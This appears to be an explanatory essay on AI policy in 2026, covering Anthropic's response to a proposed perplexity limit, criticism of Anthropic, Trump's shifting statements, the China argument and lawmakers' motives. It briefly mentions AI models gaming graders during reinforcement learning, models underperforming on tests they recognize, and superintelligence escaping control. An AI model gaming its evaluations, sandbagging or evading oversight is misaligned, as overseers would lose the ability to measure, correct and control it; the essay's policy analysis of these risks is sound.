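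Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 with Anthropic's figures and offered to work together, but he criticized the measure. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that using it would push them toward more reinforcement learning. For example, a company that had reached the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and train it harder on hacking or research tasks.

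Kaplan's last objection is particularly important for safety. A limit on perplexity alone might encourage reinforcement learning, the kind of training most clearly linked to unintended goals. OpenAI's o3, for example, became more inclined to follow its grader's preferences during reinforcement learning. A better agreement would probably combine perplexity with tests of what finished models can do, such as how long a task they can complete. But models that recognize these tests might underperform on them, which is harder to do on perplexity.

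On November 18, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement's organizers also pointed out that Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February. They had counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

A company may sincerely want a slowdown and still refuse to start one, as the economic models of AI races predict. This explains the contradiction but does not excuse it, because a company that helps set the pace also makes it harder for everyone else to slow down.

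### The case against slowing down

Opponents of AI rules argue that they delay useful products and help China. In a December 2025 order, Trump called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy to keep the United States dominant in AI and warned that state laws "threaten to stymie innovation", according to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"*. A developer that has to follow 50 state laws may spend more on lawyers than on safety. If AI would otherwise cure diseases sooner, people will die because of the delay.

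Government control also has dangers. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the June order could let officials punish companies they dislike. The Defense Department had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Anthropic is fighting in court.

These objections are much stronger against some rules than others. Publishing a safety plan takes a few employees and hardly delays a model. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favors light regulation, supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. If superintelligence turned out to be safe, banning it would do far more harm than requiring companies to publish safety plans.

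The argument about China is strongest against a halt by the United States alone. Suppose the first superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of escaping control, whoever builds it. If the United States stops and China builds it instead, the risk is still 10 percent, and China gets the power and profits in the other 90 percent of cases. But if the United States is six months ahead and spends three of those months on safety work that lowers the risk to 8 percent, it still finishes first, and everyone, including the Chinese, is safer. An agreement that both countries could verify would allow a longer delay, so the argument is a reason to seek one as well as not to stop alone.

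Trump's supporters disagree about whether the government should require tests of the most capable AI models. In May, *Trump to sign order on AI oversight as security fears mount* (Freifeld, Rozen and Renshaw, 2026) reported that populists such as Steve Bannon wanted mandatory government tests, while the investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks resisted them. The government also expanded its model testing that month, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change from trying to beat China without guardrails.

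Trump's own statements went back and forth during the fall. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that he signed the accord two weeks later and on October 4 announced a task force, due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave America far behind China, Reuters reported. On November 19, Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

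His tone about the danger changed more than his policy. In both the spring and the fall he accepted voluntary checks and avoided binding ones, and he said nothing in November to suggest that he had come to believe in the risk of extinction.

### What can we infer about motives?

People who disagree about why a law is needed can still vote for it. Suppose that in a legislature of 100 members, 25 support an AI bill because they fear cyberattacks, 15 because they fear extinction and 15 because they want to protect consumers. The bill passes with 55 votes, but it would have failed without the 15 who fear extinction, or without either of the other groups. It therefore makes little sense to look for one real reason behind the law.

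Some bills also compromise between different aims. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a proposal that would require large developers to address "catastrophic" risks and stop states from regulating AI development for three years. A member of Congress could vote for it because they fear a catastrophe or because they want to block California's law.

The details of a law are often better evidence of its purpose than its preamble. California and New York make developers assess the dangers of models they use only internally, including the danger that a model gets around oversight. This duty makes little sense as consumer protection, because a model can't mislead customers who can't use it, but it is good evidence that some of the people who wrote these laws took loss of control seriously. The low maximum penalties suggest that they were not trying to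 make developers pay for a risk to everyone's life. New York also lowered its threshold from 100 victims to 50, which looks more like an effort to match California's law than a new estimate of the danger.

Companies' motives are harder to judge from what they sign than from what they do next. Each signer of the White House Accord might want safer models, better publicity or a reason for Congress not to regulate it, and the promises are easy to make whatever the motive. A company that delays a profitable model because of a bad audit probably wants more than publicity.

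Although the November statement against Anthropic was blunt, people signed it for opposite reasons. Its signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. They included Max Tegmark, who has warned of extinction for years, and Steven Pinker, who has long dismissed such warnings. Unlike the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, which at least showed that its signers took extinction seriously, the November statement mainly shows that its signers distrust Anthropic.

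Casar's proposed ban on recursive self-improvement would be a better test of how many legislators accept the existential argument. It would do little about deepfakes or chatbots that harm children, and it would slow American companies in the area where they most want to stay ahead of China. Some members might support it to protect jobs, but legislators probably have few other reasons to vote for it unless they worry about losing control of AI.
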